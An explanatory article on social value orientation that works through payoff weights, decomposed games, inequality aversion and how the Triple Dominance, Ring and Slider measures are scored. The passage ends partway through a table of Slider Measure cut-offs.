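# Social value orientation: defining prosociality by how people weigh others' outcomes

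## What social value orientation is and where the idea came from

Social value orientation (SVO) is a psychological measure of how much weight a person gives to another person's outcome relative to their own. Researchers ask people to choose between allocations of points or money, such as the three below. Respondents imagine that the other person is a stranger they will never knowingly meet, and pick the option they prefer. Every point is valuable to the person who receives it.

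| Option | You get | The other gets | Sum | Your lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 300 | 860 | 260 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| C | 490 | 90 | 580 | 400 |

The item comes from the Triple Dominance Measure, a nine-item questionnaire that Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997) printed in full in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*. The measure has this name because each option beats the other two on one criterion.

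Option A gives the chooser the most points, 60 more than B, but gives the stranger 200 fewer than B. Choosing A is scored as individualistic, and choosing B is scored as prosocial. Option C is the worst of the three for both people, with 70 fewer points than A for the chooser and 210 fewer for the stranger. Someone who cared only about their own points would never choose C, but it gives the chooser the largest lead over the stranger, so choosing it is scored as competitive.

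A single answer can fit several motives. A person who wants the largest total, a person who wants equality and a pure altruist would all choose option B, because it has the largest sum, is the only equal split and gives the stranger the most. Similarly, a person might choose C to be ahead or to see the other do badly. The other eight items have the same structure, so answering all nine makes the classification more stable but doesn't distinguish between these motives.

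### Payoffs and social dilemmas

A payoff is what a person receives from an outcome, such as points or money, not counting any concern for others. In option A, the chooser's payoff is 560 and the other person's is 300. SVO measures how much the chooser cares about the other person's 300.

The concept grew out of research on social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) gives everyday examples, such as doing the dishes before anyone asks or taking the time to prepare for a meeting with colleagues. Each person would rather the others did the work, but a household or team does not function well if everyone acts on that preference.

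The standard laboratory version is the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) call it arguably the most important model of social dilemmas. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
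|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and sucker's payoff (S). Here, a player who defects against a cooperator earns T, which is 5, and the cooperator earns S, which is 0. Each player earns R, which is 3, if both cooperate, and P, which is 1, if both defect. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, take the ordering T > R > P > S as the basic structure of every social dilemma.

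Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who looks only at their own payoff should therefore defect whatever they expect the other to do. Two such players end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. With these numbers, mutual cooperation also gives the pair the highest total, 6, compared with 5 when only one player defects and 2 when both do.

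### Why a move in the game does not reveal a motive

In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers took this way of describing conflicts of interest from game theory, along with the working assumption that players try to maximise their own payoffs. On that assumption, everybody should defect in a single round. As Pletzer and colleagues recount, individuals in experiments instead varied considerably in their choices, and researchers began to look for motives beyond self-interest.

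The prisoner's dilemma was a poor way to identify players' motives, because the experimenter would record the same move for players who defected for different reasons. A player might defect out of greed, expecting the other to cooperate and wanting 5 points instead of 3. Another might be happy with 3 points each but defect out of fear, expecting the other to defect and preferring 1 point to 0. A third might defect out of rivalry, caring only about the gap between the two scores. Defecting puts this player 5 points ahead of a cooperator instead of level, and level with a defector instead of 5 points behind, so it improves their relative score by 5 points in either case.

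Cooperation is also hard to interpret. When the same two people play many rounds, an entirely selfish player may cooperate for a while because angering their partner would leave them worse off later. A player's move depends on both what they want and what they expect the other to do, and one observed choice cannot separate the two. Van Lange and colleagues wrote in their 2007 chapter that nobody ever sees another person's motives directly, only how people react to each other.

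### Decomposed games

In *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968), the social psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock proposed getting round this by removing the other player's move. In a decomposed game, one person chooses between pairs of payoffs, each with one payoff for themselves and one for somebody else, and the other person can't affect the result. The three-way choice at the start of this section is a decomposed game. Because the other person has no move, neither fear of being exploited nor hope of exploiting a cooperator can explain the choice, as they can in the prisoner's dilemma.

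The word "decomposed" makes most sense with an example. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and imagine that each player separately either keeps 1 point or gives the other player 2. If both give, each has 2. If both keep, each has 1. A keeper who meets a giver finishes with 3 and the giver with 0. The whole matrix comes apart into two solo choices, and an experimenter can study one of them alone. (Not every prisoner's dilemma splits like this. It requires T + S to equal R + P, which fails for 5, 3, 1 and 0.)

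The task separates wants from expectations very well, though perhaps not perfectly in practice. In 1997, Van Lange and colleagues told respondents that the stranger would also be making choices that gave points to both of them. They did this deliberately, to make the task feel somewhat interdependent. A respondent who expected stingy treatment could therefore answer stingily in return. But the points each option gives are fixed whatever the respondent expects, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, what a player expects the other to do changes the points they can expect from each choice.

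### From a list of motives to a circle

Early work treated maximising your own payoff, the joint payoff, and your lead over the other person as separate motives. In *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games*, Griesinger and Livingston (1973) showed that these motives are particular values of a single parameter, which they called motivational orientation. It represents the relative weights a person assigns to their own and the other's outcomes.

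The geometry is simple enough to do on squared paper. Draw your own payoff along the horizontal axis and the other's payoff up the vertical one, so that every allocation is a point. An orientation is then a direction, the way a person would like the outcome to move:

- An individualist wants to go straight to the right, towards more for themselves, with no interest in up or down. Call this 0°.
- Someone who wants the largest sum wants to go up and to the right equally, at 45°.
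- An altruist wants to go straight up, at 90°.
- A competitor wants to go right and down, at −45°, because a point gained and a point taken from the other widen the lead by the same amount.

When the available allocations lie on a circle around the origin, each direction has exactly one favourite point, the one furthest along that direction. A researcher can therefore infer a person's direction from the point they choose. The person is modelled as maximising a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with the angle of the direction setting the weights.

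Because the motives are arranged on a circle, people can also fall between the named positions. A person at 20° gives the other's payoff some weight, but less than their own. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) therefore treat SVO as a continuous quantity and the types as a coarser description of it. They define SVO as how much someone will sacrifice to make another person better or worse off. The left half of the circle represents people who want less for themselves, whom researchers seldom encounter.

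The circle cannot represent a preference for equality, because no single direction describes it. From an allocation of 560 for self and 300 for the other, an egalitarian wants to move left or up, but from 300 for self and 560 for the other, they want to move right or down. This matters because the usual definition of a prosocial person combines high joint outcomes with equal ones, and the two can conflict. Offered either 500 each or 600 for self and 900 for the other, a person who wants the largest sum takes the second option and a strict egalitarian takes the first. Murphy and colleagues consider these substantially different motivations and criticise earlier tests for not distinguishing them.

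The idea also influenced general theories of social behaviour. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's earlier work had largely assumed rational self-interest, but in 1978 they published a theory of interdependence in which people transform their initial preferences before acting. Van Lange and colleagues credit Messick, McClintock and their collaborators with inspiring this change. For example, two friends might prefer different films but want to go to the cinema together. Kelley and Thibaut called these initial preferences the given matrix. Each friend then considers the other's enjoyment, the fairness of taking turns, or the pleasure of getting their own way. The resulting preferences, called the effective matrix, guide what they do. On this account, an orientation is a person's habitual way of making the transformation, often with little or no conscious thought.

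### The types

Most research on social value orientation uses three types. Prosocial people give positive weight to both payoffs and seek high joint or equal outcomes. Individualistic people give weight to their own payoff and little or none to the other person's. Competitive people give positive weight to their own payoff and negative weight to the other person's because they seek an advantage. Researchers often group individualists and competitors together as "proself", although an individualist will let the other person have more if their own payoff stays the same, while a competitor will give up some of their own payoff to prevent it.

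Altruists, who put the other person's payoff first and would accept a loss to raise it, are rarer, and many studies leave them out. The Triple Dominance Measure cannot distinguish them from prosocial people, because the prosocial option is always the best one for the other person. A choice between 85 points each and a split of 50 for oneself and 100 for the other person can separate the two groups. A prosocial person takes the 85 points each, which is equal and has the larger total, while an altruist gives up 35 points so that the other person gets 15 more.

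### A definition by preference

In 1997, Van Lange and colleagues defined SVO as "stable preferences for certain patterns of outcomes for oneself and others". In this sense, a person is prosocial because of the outcomes they want. Their actions, their beliefs about other people and the results they achieve may be evidence of their orientation or consequences of it, but they are not the orientation itself. Players can therefore keep the same orientation while acting against type, as when a prosocial player defects out of fear or an individualist cooperates for twenty rounds to keep a profitable partner.

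Behavioural definitions count any helpful or cooperative act as prosocial, whatever the person wanted from it. This makes prosociality much easier to observe, but it classes a prosocial player who defects out of fear as selfish and a calculating partner who cooperates as kind, the reverse of how social value orientation classes them.

The preference-based definition has a drawback, since a researcher must infer what people want from what they do, even if that is only circling a letter on a form. MacCrimmon and Messick (1976) made this assumption explicit in *A framework for social motives*. A person shows a social motive when they consider others' outcomes when choosing, and the motive appears in their preferences over allocations. Choices in a decomposed game are still behaviour, but the setting leaves fewer possible explanations for them.

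Prosocial and competitive people can still be rational. Rational choice theory, the standard account of consistent decision-making, requires people to have coherent preferences, and any claim about what those preferences are is a further assumption. The competitor who gives up 70 points to lower a stranger's score by 210 is choosing consistently with what they want. Murphy and colleagues point out that narrow self-interest is one social value orientation, the perfectly individualistic one. Murphy and Ackermann, in *Social Value Orientation*, grant that the assumption of self-interest is precise and powerful but add that it is often wrong.

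Economists study much the same thing under the name "social preferences", and Fehr and Charness (2023) review the large literature on it. Van Lange (2011) describes SVO as extending and complementing economic models that also go beyond self-interest. The terms differ in that economists also count reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness and punish unkindness, as a social preference. Reciprocity depends on what the other person did or meant to do. If a generous act and a mean one led to the same payoffs for both people, a fixed pair of weights on those payoffs would not distinguish between them.

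## How the weights turn payoffs into choices

Griesinger and Livingston's circle leads to a simple formula for a person's choices. If an angle gives the direction in which someone would like the outcome to move, the value they place on an allocation is

U = cos(angle) × own payoff + sin(angle) × other's payoff

and they choose the available option with the highest U. This angle is the weight angle. At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the person's own payoff counts. At 45° both are about 0.71, so the two payoffs count equally. Below 0° the sine is negative, so points for the other lower U.

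Multiplying every U by the same positive number doesn't change which option has the highest U. For angles between −90° and 90°, the cosine is positive, so we can divide by it and write U = own + w × other, where w is tan(angle). A person would give up at most w of their own points for the other to gain one. At 20°, w is about 0.36. A person will make a sacrifice if the points they lose, divided by the points the other gains, is less than their w.

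In the three-way choice from the Triple Dominance Measure, option B gives the chooser 60 fewer points than option A and the stranger 200 more. Someone would prefer B to A if their w is above 60/200, or 0.3, which is an angle of 16.7°. Option C gives the chooser 70 fewer points than A and the stranger 210 fewer, so only someone with a w below −1/3, or −18.4°, would prefer it to A. Everyone in between chooses A, the individualistic answer, which therefore covers quite a wide range of people, including some who care a little about the stranger and some who mildly resent the stranger's gains.

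### Effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

Kelley and Thibaut call the points in a game's matrix the given payoffs, and they call U, which guides the choice, the effective payoff. The table below shows how four players transform the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, using own + w × other.

| Weight angle | w | Both cooperate | You defect, other cooperates | You cooperate, other defects | Both defect |
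|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0° | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 26.6° | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 45° | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

You are choosing between the first two outcomes if the other player cooperates, and between the last two if the other player defects. The players at −45° and 0° do better by defecting in both cases, while the player at 45° does better by cooperating in both. For the 45° player, the effective game is no longer a dilemma, even though the points are the same.

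The player at 26.6° defects against a cooperator (5 versus 4.5) and cooperates with a defector (2.5 versus 1.5). The choices differ because each has its own threshold.

- **Against a cooperator**, cooperating gives 3 points each and defecting gives 5 to you and 0 to the other. Cooperating costs you 2 and benefits the other by 3, so you cooperate if 3 × sin(angle) is greater than 2 × cos(angle). That requires tan(angle) above 2/3, or an angle above 33.7°.
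- **Against a defector**, cooperating gives you 0 and the other 5, and defecting gives 1 each. Cooperating costs you 1 and benefits the other by 4. The threshold is tan(angle) = 1/4, or 14.0°.

A player with an angle below 14.0° always defects, and one with an angle above 33.7° always cooperates. Anyone in between cooperates only with defectors, because in this game a player gives up fewer of their own points for each point given to a defector than for each point given to a cooperator.

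A player at 26.6° becomes less cooperative as they grow more confident that the other will cooperate. This is the reverse of conditional cooperation, which experimenters often observe and in which people cooperate only when they expect others to. If p is the probability that the other will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2.5 + 2p to this player and defecting is worth 1.5 + 3.5p, so they cooperate only if p is below 2/3. When two such players meet, the stable outcomes are those where one cooperates and the other defects. The defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0, but the cooperator still prefers this to both getting 1.

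### When beliefs do not matter

The reversal depends on the payoffs as well as on the formula. If the four payoffs are T, R, P and S, the threshold for w is (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector. T − R measures greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and P − S measures fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the game above, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1.

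Changing the payoffs to 4, 3, 2 and 0 makes greed worth 1 and fear 2. The thresholds are now 1/3 (18.4°) against a cooperator and 1 (45°) against a defector. A player at 30° therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, with a fixed weight on the other's payoff and no separate concern for fairness. An experimenter who sees conditional cooperation in a game like this can't conclude that the player is maximizing anything more complicated than a weighted sum of the two payoffs.

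The two thresholds are equal exactly when T − R equals P − S, which is also when the game can be split into two solo choices. Suppose that cooperating takes 1 point from you and gives the other player 3, whatever the other player does. The payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. Both thresholds equal your loss divided by the other player's gain, which is 1/3, or 18.4°.

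In this giving game, players cooperate with everyone if their angle is above 18.4° and with no one if it is below. What they think the other player will do affects how many points they expect to finish with, but not which move is better. If the formula fully described people's motives, changing their expectations would not change their choices in this game.

### Adding a dislike of inequality

A second motive can bring expectations back in. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, give an example of a utility function with a separate term for the gap between the two payoffs:

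U = own + w × other − k × |own − other|

The vertical bars give the size of the difference, regardless of who is ahead, and k is how much the person dislikes each point of that difference. Here is the giving game for a player with w = 0.2 and k = 0.15.

| Outcome | Own, other | Own + 0.2 × other | Inequality penalty | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| You defect, other cooperates | 3, −1 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
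| You cooperate, other defects | −1, 3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, this player would always defect, because a w of 0.2 is an angle of only 11.3°. With the penalty, they cooperate with a cooperator (2.4 beats 2.2) and defect against a defector (0 beats −1.0). Exploiting a cooperator or being exploited by a defector opens a gap of 4 points between the players, which matching the other player's move avoids.

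The single threshold of 1/3 has become two, (1 − 4k)/3 against a cooperator and (1 + 4k)/3 against a defector. With k at 0.15, anyone with a w between 0.13 and 0.53 is a conditional cooperator. The example player gains 0.2 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 1.0 by cooperating with a defector, so they cooperate only if they think the other player's chance of cooperating is above 5/6. Two such players could settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what each expects the other to do.

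A small penalty doesn't always produce conditional cooperation. In the 5-3-1-0 game, the same player values cooperating with a cooperator at 3.6 and exploiting them at 4.25, so they defect against everyone. With w still at 0.2, they would cooperate conditionally only if k were above 0.28.

The penalty makes the example player's weights depend on who is ahead. When the player is ahead, U is 0.85 × own + 0.35 × other, a weight angle of 22.4°. When the player is behind, U is 1.15 × own + 0.05 × other, an angle of 2.5°. Because the same person has two weight angles, no single direction on the circle can represent a preference for equality.

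Conditional cooperation could also come from weights that change. Ackermann and his co-authors define reciprocity as the difference between a person's orientation towards someone they know nothing about and their orientation once they know something about that person. A player whose w fell on meeting a defector would make the same choices in the giving game as the inequality-averse player in the table. The two would differ if chance, rather than the other person, had produced the unequal payoffs. The inequality-averse player would still want to reduce the gap, but the reciprocator would have no reason to lower w, because the other person did not cause the gap.

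### Joint gain and equality as separate motives

Van Lange's integrative model, published in 1999 in *The Pursuit of Joint Outcomes and Equality in Outcomes*, combines the two concerns. In the notation above, prosocial people have positive w and k, individualists have values near zero for both, and competitors have a negative w.

The model helps explain how a prosocial person can be generous in a questionnaire and unforgiving in a game. Someone at 45° who cared only about joint gain would keep giving to a partner who never gave back, because each gift raises the total. If they also cared enough about equality, they would stop. Ackermann and colleagues cite several papers, including the 1999 one, that suggest prosocial people are more likely than others to return a partner's cooperation.

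Economists had arrived at a closely related idea. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that some people are inequity averse: they dislike having less than others and also, usually to a lesser degree, having more. For two people, their formula is

U = own − α × (amount by which you are behind) − β × (amount by which you are ahead)

with α at least as large as β, and β at least 0 but below 1. For two people, the formula with w and k is the same one with different constants. Dividing it by 1 + w gives α = (k − w)/(1 + w) and β = (k + w)/(1 + w). If w is zero, α and β both equal k.

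The models differ when w is positive, because α is then smaller than β, which Fehr and Schmidt's restriction rules out. The example player has a β of 0.29 and an α of −0.04, so they are slightly pleased when someone who is already ahead of them gains another point. A player in Fehr and Schmidt's model is never pleased by this, but a prosocial person in the integrative model can be if they care more about joint gain than about equality.

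These cases lead to different choices when the options are 500 points each or 600 for oneself and 900 for the other. Someone with w = 0 and k = 0.5 values the first option at 500 and the second at 450, and so takes the equal split even though it leaves both people with fewer points. Someone with the same k but a w of 0.2 values them at 600 and 630, and so takes the unequal split. Both dislike inequality equally, but the second person also gives weight to the other's points.

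Psychologists disagree about whether maximising the joint outcome and seeking equality belong together as motives. In 2011, Van Lange still defined the prosocial orientation by both. Eek and Gärling (2008), in *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations*, argue for putting equality first. They attribute a person's choice of a low-standard option to a wish for an equal standard rather than a liking for a low one. In their view, a theory that describes cooperators as maximising the joint outcome is wrong about what many of them want.

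Another difficulty is that individualists may care about equality too. *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?* (van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer, 2006) reports experiments in which individualists demanded equal outcomes in interdependent situations just as prosocial people did. The formula can accommodate this with a player who has w = 0 and k = 0.3. This player has no wish to benefit anyone else, but in the giving game they value mutual cooperation at 2 and exploiting a cooperator at 1.8, so they cooperate purely to avoid a gap. But van den Bergh and colleagues suggest that fairness norms may override a person's orientation. The demand for equality might then come from a rule about how to behave rather than a preference over outcomes, and we could not tell which from a fitted value of k.

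Inequality aversion can also look like competitiveness. When that last player is behind, their formula becomes 1.3 × own − 0.3 × other, an angle of −13.0°, and they would give up some of their own payoff to reduce the other's. The same ambiguity arises in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers. Jamison (2011) points out in *Games with Synergistic Preferences* that altruism alone cannot explain this, because a rejection hurts both people. The explanation must include some negative concern for the other person's payoff. With $10 to divide, a competitor at −45° would reject anything under $5, and a player with w = 0 and k = 0.5 would reject anything under $2.50. Both would reject $2, the competitor to avoid losing and the inequality-averse player to avoid an unfair split.

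### Why straight lines give all-or-nothing answers

All these formulas add up payoffs with fixed weights, which makes some of their predictions too extreme. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum, typically around $10, and the other has to accept. Each dollar given away costs the dictator one dollar, so the formulas predict that a person below 45° will keep everything and a person above 45° will give everything away. Adding an inequality penalty makes an even split possible too, and the dictator prefers it to keeping everything if w + 2k is more than 1. The formulas still don't predict a gift of $1 or $2, except when it ties with other splits, but people in experiments do give such amounts.

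Jamison gets an in-between gift by letting the value of an extra dollar for one person depend on how much the other already has. If the dictator gives equal weight to their own payoff and to the square root of the two payoffs multiplied together, they keep about $8.54 of the $10. He says this agrees remarkably well with the average division in experiments, but offers it only as an illustration. A curved formula fits small gifts better, but a single angle no longer describes the person, because their willingness to give depends on the payoffs they start from.

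### Payoffs or satisfaction?

The formulas above all weight the other person's payoff, not their satisfaction. If the other player receives 5 points, someone at 30° counts those points the same whether the other player is delighted, bored or upset about how little the giver kept. This is a practical choice for a measure based on decomposed games, because respondents know how many points the stranger will get but nothing about the stranger's feelings.

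Jamison thinks that weighting payoffs is inconsistent if the motive is gladness that somebody else is happy. The other person's satisfaction would then be the thing to weigh, including whatever they feel about everyone else. (He allows that firms, for example, are more likely to care about other firms' profits than about the feelings those profits cause.)

Suppose that two people each have a satisfaction equal to their own payoff plus some weight times the other's satisfaction. Call the payoffs v1 and v2, the satisfactions u1 and u2, and the weights b1 and b2:

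u1 = v1 + b1 × u2  
u2 = v2 + b2 × u1

Each satisfaction now depends on the other. Putting the second equation into the first and solving gives

u1 = (v1 + b1 × v2) / (1 − b1 × b2)

As long as b1 × b2 is less than 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so the first person ranks outcomes by v1 + b1 × v2, just as if the weight had been on the other's payoff. When two people care about each other, the feedback between their feelings makes both feel more strongly about the outcome without changing what either one chooses.

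With three people, it does matter whether the weights apply to payoffs or to satisfaction. Anna might care about Ben, and Ben about his daughter, each with a weight of 0.5, while Anna doesn't care about the daughter directly. If the weights apply to payoffs, the daughter's payoff has no weight in Anna's choices. If they apply to satisfaction, it has a weight of 0.25, because Anna cares about Ben's satisfaction, which depends partly on his daughter's.

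More surprisingly, Jamison finds that with two people, it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish player than with another altruist. His altruist gives a weight of one half to her own payoff and one half to the other's satisfaction. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 0 each for mutual cooperation, −6 each for mutual defection and −9 for a lone cooperator. An altruist who defects against a cooperating selfish player has a satisfaction of −3, compared with 0 for cooperating. If her cooperating opponent is also an altruist, her satisfaction from defecting is −1. Jamison explains that defection hurts an altruistic opponent less because the opponent gets some satisfaction from the defector's gain.

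However, the result depends on making the two weights add up to 1, which Jamison does for convenience. An altruist's own losses then count only half as much toward her satisfaction, so her opponent has less to worry about. Jamison notes that most earlier models counted each person's own payoff in full. In those models, the derivation above applies, and the other player's altruism has no effect on the choice.

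Weights on satisfaction can also produce nonsense if people care about each other too much. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives several examples. If each of two people is 1 unit more satisfied than the other, no pair of satisfaction levels fits. If each person's satisfaction is the square root of the other's, then 0 each and 1 each both fit, so the payoffs don't determine how satisfied the two people are. If each person's satisfaction is their own payoff plus twice the other's satisfaction, the equations have only one solution, but in it both people become less satisfied when either payoff goes up.

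Jamison avoids this by calculating satisfaction in rounds. Each person starts from their own payoff, then repeatedly adjusts for the other's latest satisfaction. He allows only weights for which this process converges. For two people, it is enough that each weight lies between −1 and 1. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks more generally when such a system gives each person one definite set of preferences over allocations. The cosine-sine formula avoids the problem at every angle because the other's payoff is a fixed number that doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction.

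Ray and Vohra prove something close to the claim that people who care about each other's satisfaction have no social dilemmas, but only for games in which other people's actions affect you solely through how satisfied those people end up. If the satisfactions in such a game are well defined and respond smoothly to one another, every equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make somebody better off without making anyone worse off. The theorem holds whether people love or hate each other. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player's defection takes points away from you directly, however they feel about it. In Jamison's model, payoffs still depend on both players' moves, and two selfish players still defect on each other.

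## How the tests work and how they are scored

To estimate someone's weight angle, a researcher offers them a series of payoff pairs and infers the angle from their choices. According to Pletzer and colleagues, researchers have usually used the Triple Dominance Measure, the Ring Measure or the Slider Measure. These tests offer different pairs and retain different information from the answers, so the same person can come out as prosocial on one test and individualistic on another.

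### The Triple Dominance Measure

The nine items of the Triple Dominance Measure are close variations on the choice between 560/300, 500/500 and 490/90 (own payoff first). In every item, the individualistic option gives the chooser 50 to 70 points more than the prosocial option and the other person 190 to 210 points less. The questionnaire, *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, includes a key that assigns each option to a type. Anyone who gives six or more answers of one type is classified as that type, and everyone else is unclassified.

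The test records only a count of each person's answers. A person with a weight angle of 25° and a person at 80° both give nine prosocial answers, so the researcher can't tell them apart.

A person who values outcomes at own + w × other chooses the prosocial option over the individualistic one when w is greater than the own points lost divided by the points the other person gains. Across the nine items, this ratio ranges from 50/210 (0.24) to 70/190 (0.37), and in four of them it is 60/200 (0.3). Someone with a w just below 0.3 therefore gives three prosocial and six individualistic answers, while someone just above it gives seven prosocial and two individualistic ones. This puts the border between individualists and prosocials at a weight angle of 16.7°. By the same calculation, the border between individualists and competitors is at −16.7°.

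So everyone with fixed linear weights gets a type, unless their weights fall exactly on the border between two types. People who end up unclassified must be choosing their answers in some other way. Some may be answering carelessly, but Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, point out that a respondent might deliberately give five prosocial and four individualistic answers to express a mixed orientation. Researchers who follow the six-answer rule discard this person's data. *Instruments*, a guide to personality measures for researchers on social dilemmas, suggests a partial remedy, which is to classify people as proself if at least six of their answers are either individualistic or competitive.

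### The Ring Measure

The Ring Measure, from a 1984 paper by Wim Liebrand, follows Griesinger and Livingston's circle more literally. It typically has 24 points spaced 15° apart around a circle, and the respondent chooses between each pair of neighbours. The circle is usually centred on zero, so many options involve losses. In an item from UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, you choose between getting $14.50 while the other person loses $3.90 and getting $13.00 while the other person loses $7.00. An individualist takes the first option because it pays them more, while a competitor takes the second because it widens their lead from $18.40 to $20.00.

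To score the test, the researcher adds up the amounts the person chose for themselves and, separately, the amounts they chose for the other. These two totals are the coordinates of the tip of an arrow drawn from the centre of the circle, and the arrow's angle is the person's score.

This works because a person with fixed linear weights always picks whichever of two neighbouring points is nearer to their preferred direction. They choose the point closest to that direction twice, the opposite point never, and every other point once. All 24 points add up to zero, so the person's choices add up to the closest point minus its opposite. The arrow therefore points at the closest point and is twice as long as the circle's radius. For such a person, the Ring score is the weight angle, rounded to the nearest 15°.

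The arrow's length shows how consistent the answers are. Random choices largely cancel out and leave a short arrow. Researchers often exclude participants whose arrow is shorter than 60% of the maximum, according to *Instruments*.

Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, used a version with 32 choices, half on a circle with a radius of $7.00 and half on one with a radius of $8.50. They kept the 126 of 133 people whose answers matched a consistent pattern more than 60% of the time. They then split these people into two groups by angle, "defectors" from −67.5° to 22.5° and "cooperators" from 22.5° to 112.5°. The border of 22.5° is halfway between a pure individualist and someone who maximises the sum of both people's outcomes.

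The main attraction of the Ring is that it covers the full circle, while the other two tests cover only part of it (MacCoun and Polcz, 2017, *Social Propensities*). But this makes it inefficient, because shifting someone's direction by one point changes only two of their 24 answers, and many of the choices concern directions that hardly anyone has.

The Ring also handles a dislike of inequality badly. A strict egalitarian always picks the neighbouring option with the smaller gap between the two people's payoffs. Their choices favour both the point at 45°, where both people gain equally, and the point at 225°, where both lose equally. These opposite choices cancel out, so the arrow has a length of zero. A researcher would discard this person as inconsistent, although they answered all 24 items on a single principle.

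A strict egalitarian who prefers equal losses is unusual. A more plausible person gives the other's payoff no weight but loses 0.35 points of value for every point of difference between the two payoffs (w = 0 and k = 0.35 in the formula with an inequality penalty). This person scores 7.5° on the Ring, with an arrow at 92% of the maximum length, and so counts as a very consistent individualist, but gives the prosocial answer on all nine items of the Triple Dominance Measure.

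### The Slider Measure

Murphy and colleagues built the Slider Measure around four payoff pairs, one for each of the best-known orientations: 50/100 for the altruist, 85/85 for the prosocial person, 100/50 for the individualist and 85/15 for the competitor. Apart from rounding, these pairs lie on a circle of radius 50 centred on 50/50, so nobody loses points. Six straight lines connect the four pairs, and each line is one item. The respondent picks the point they like best on each line.

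In the paper version, each line has nine marked options, and respondents also write down the payoffs they chose, which shows whether they understood the task. In the web version, they move a slider, and the payoffs update as it moves.

Researchers who pay people according to their answers also need to decide who receives the other person's share. Murphy and colleagues arranged participants in a ring, with A giving to B, B to C, and so on back to A. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019), in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure*, added a second option to their software, which pairs people and randomly picks one person in each pair whose choices count. They were concerned that, in a ring, A might give to B in the hope that someone else would compensate A.

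Each item connects two of the four pairs, so it also compares two orientations. The six comparisons together usually give a full ranking. But if someone prefers the altruistic pair to the prosocial one, the prosocial pair to the individualistic one, and the individualistic pair to the altruistic one, no ranking fits their answers. This is a loose check for careless answers, because a person who tossed a coin between the two ends of every line would still produce a consistent ranking 24 times in 64. In Murphy and colleagues' sample, 98% of people passed the check, while 780 of the 8,021 people studied by Liu and colleagues (about 10%) failed it.

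### Scoring two people

The Slider score comes from the average payoffs across the six items:

Slider score = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

Subtracting 50 measures the angle from the centre of the circle instead of from zero. The table shows scores for two people, an individualist who always chooses the most for themselves and an equality-seeker who always chooses the smallest gap between their own payoff and the other person's.

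| Item | One end | Other end | Individualist | Equality-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/85 | 85/15 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| 2 | 85/15 | 100/50 | 100/50 | 100/50 |
| 3 | 50/100 | 85/85 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| 4 | 50/100 | 85/15 | 85/15 | 63/68 |
| 5 | 100/50 | 50/100 | 100/50 | 75/75 |
| 6 | 100/50 | 85/85 | 100/50 | 85/85 |
| Average | | | 92.5/55.8 | 82.2/74.7 |

For the individualist, the formula gives arctan(5.8/42.5), which is 7.82°. For the equality-seeker it gives arctan(24.7/32.2), or 37.48°.

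The individualist's score depends on item 1, where they get 85 points whatever they choose. This individualist gave the other person 85 as well. An equally selfish person who gave the other 15 would average 44.2 for the other and score −7.82°. Someone who chose the midpoint, giving the other 50, would score 0°.

The equality-seeker's score depends slightly on the format. None of the nine options in item 4 splits the points equally, and 63/68 comes closest. On a continuous slider, the equality-seeker could choose about 64.6 each and would score 36.61°.

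The 50 in the formula has to change if the payoffs do. Crosetto and colleagues let researchers rescale the whole test, and if every payoff is doubled, their formula subtracts 100. Subtracting 50 instead would give the generous individualist a score of 24.6° and misclassify them as prosocial.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Murphy and colleagues advise against using the score to sort people into types, but they provide cut-offs for researchers who want to compare results with older studies. They calculated what a perfectly consistent person of each type would score and set the cut-offs halfway between the scores of neighbouring types.

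| Type | Score if perfectly consistent | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −16.26° | below −12.04° |
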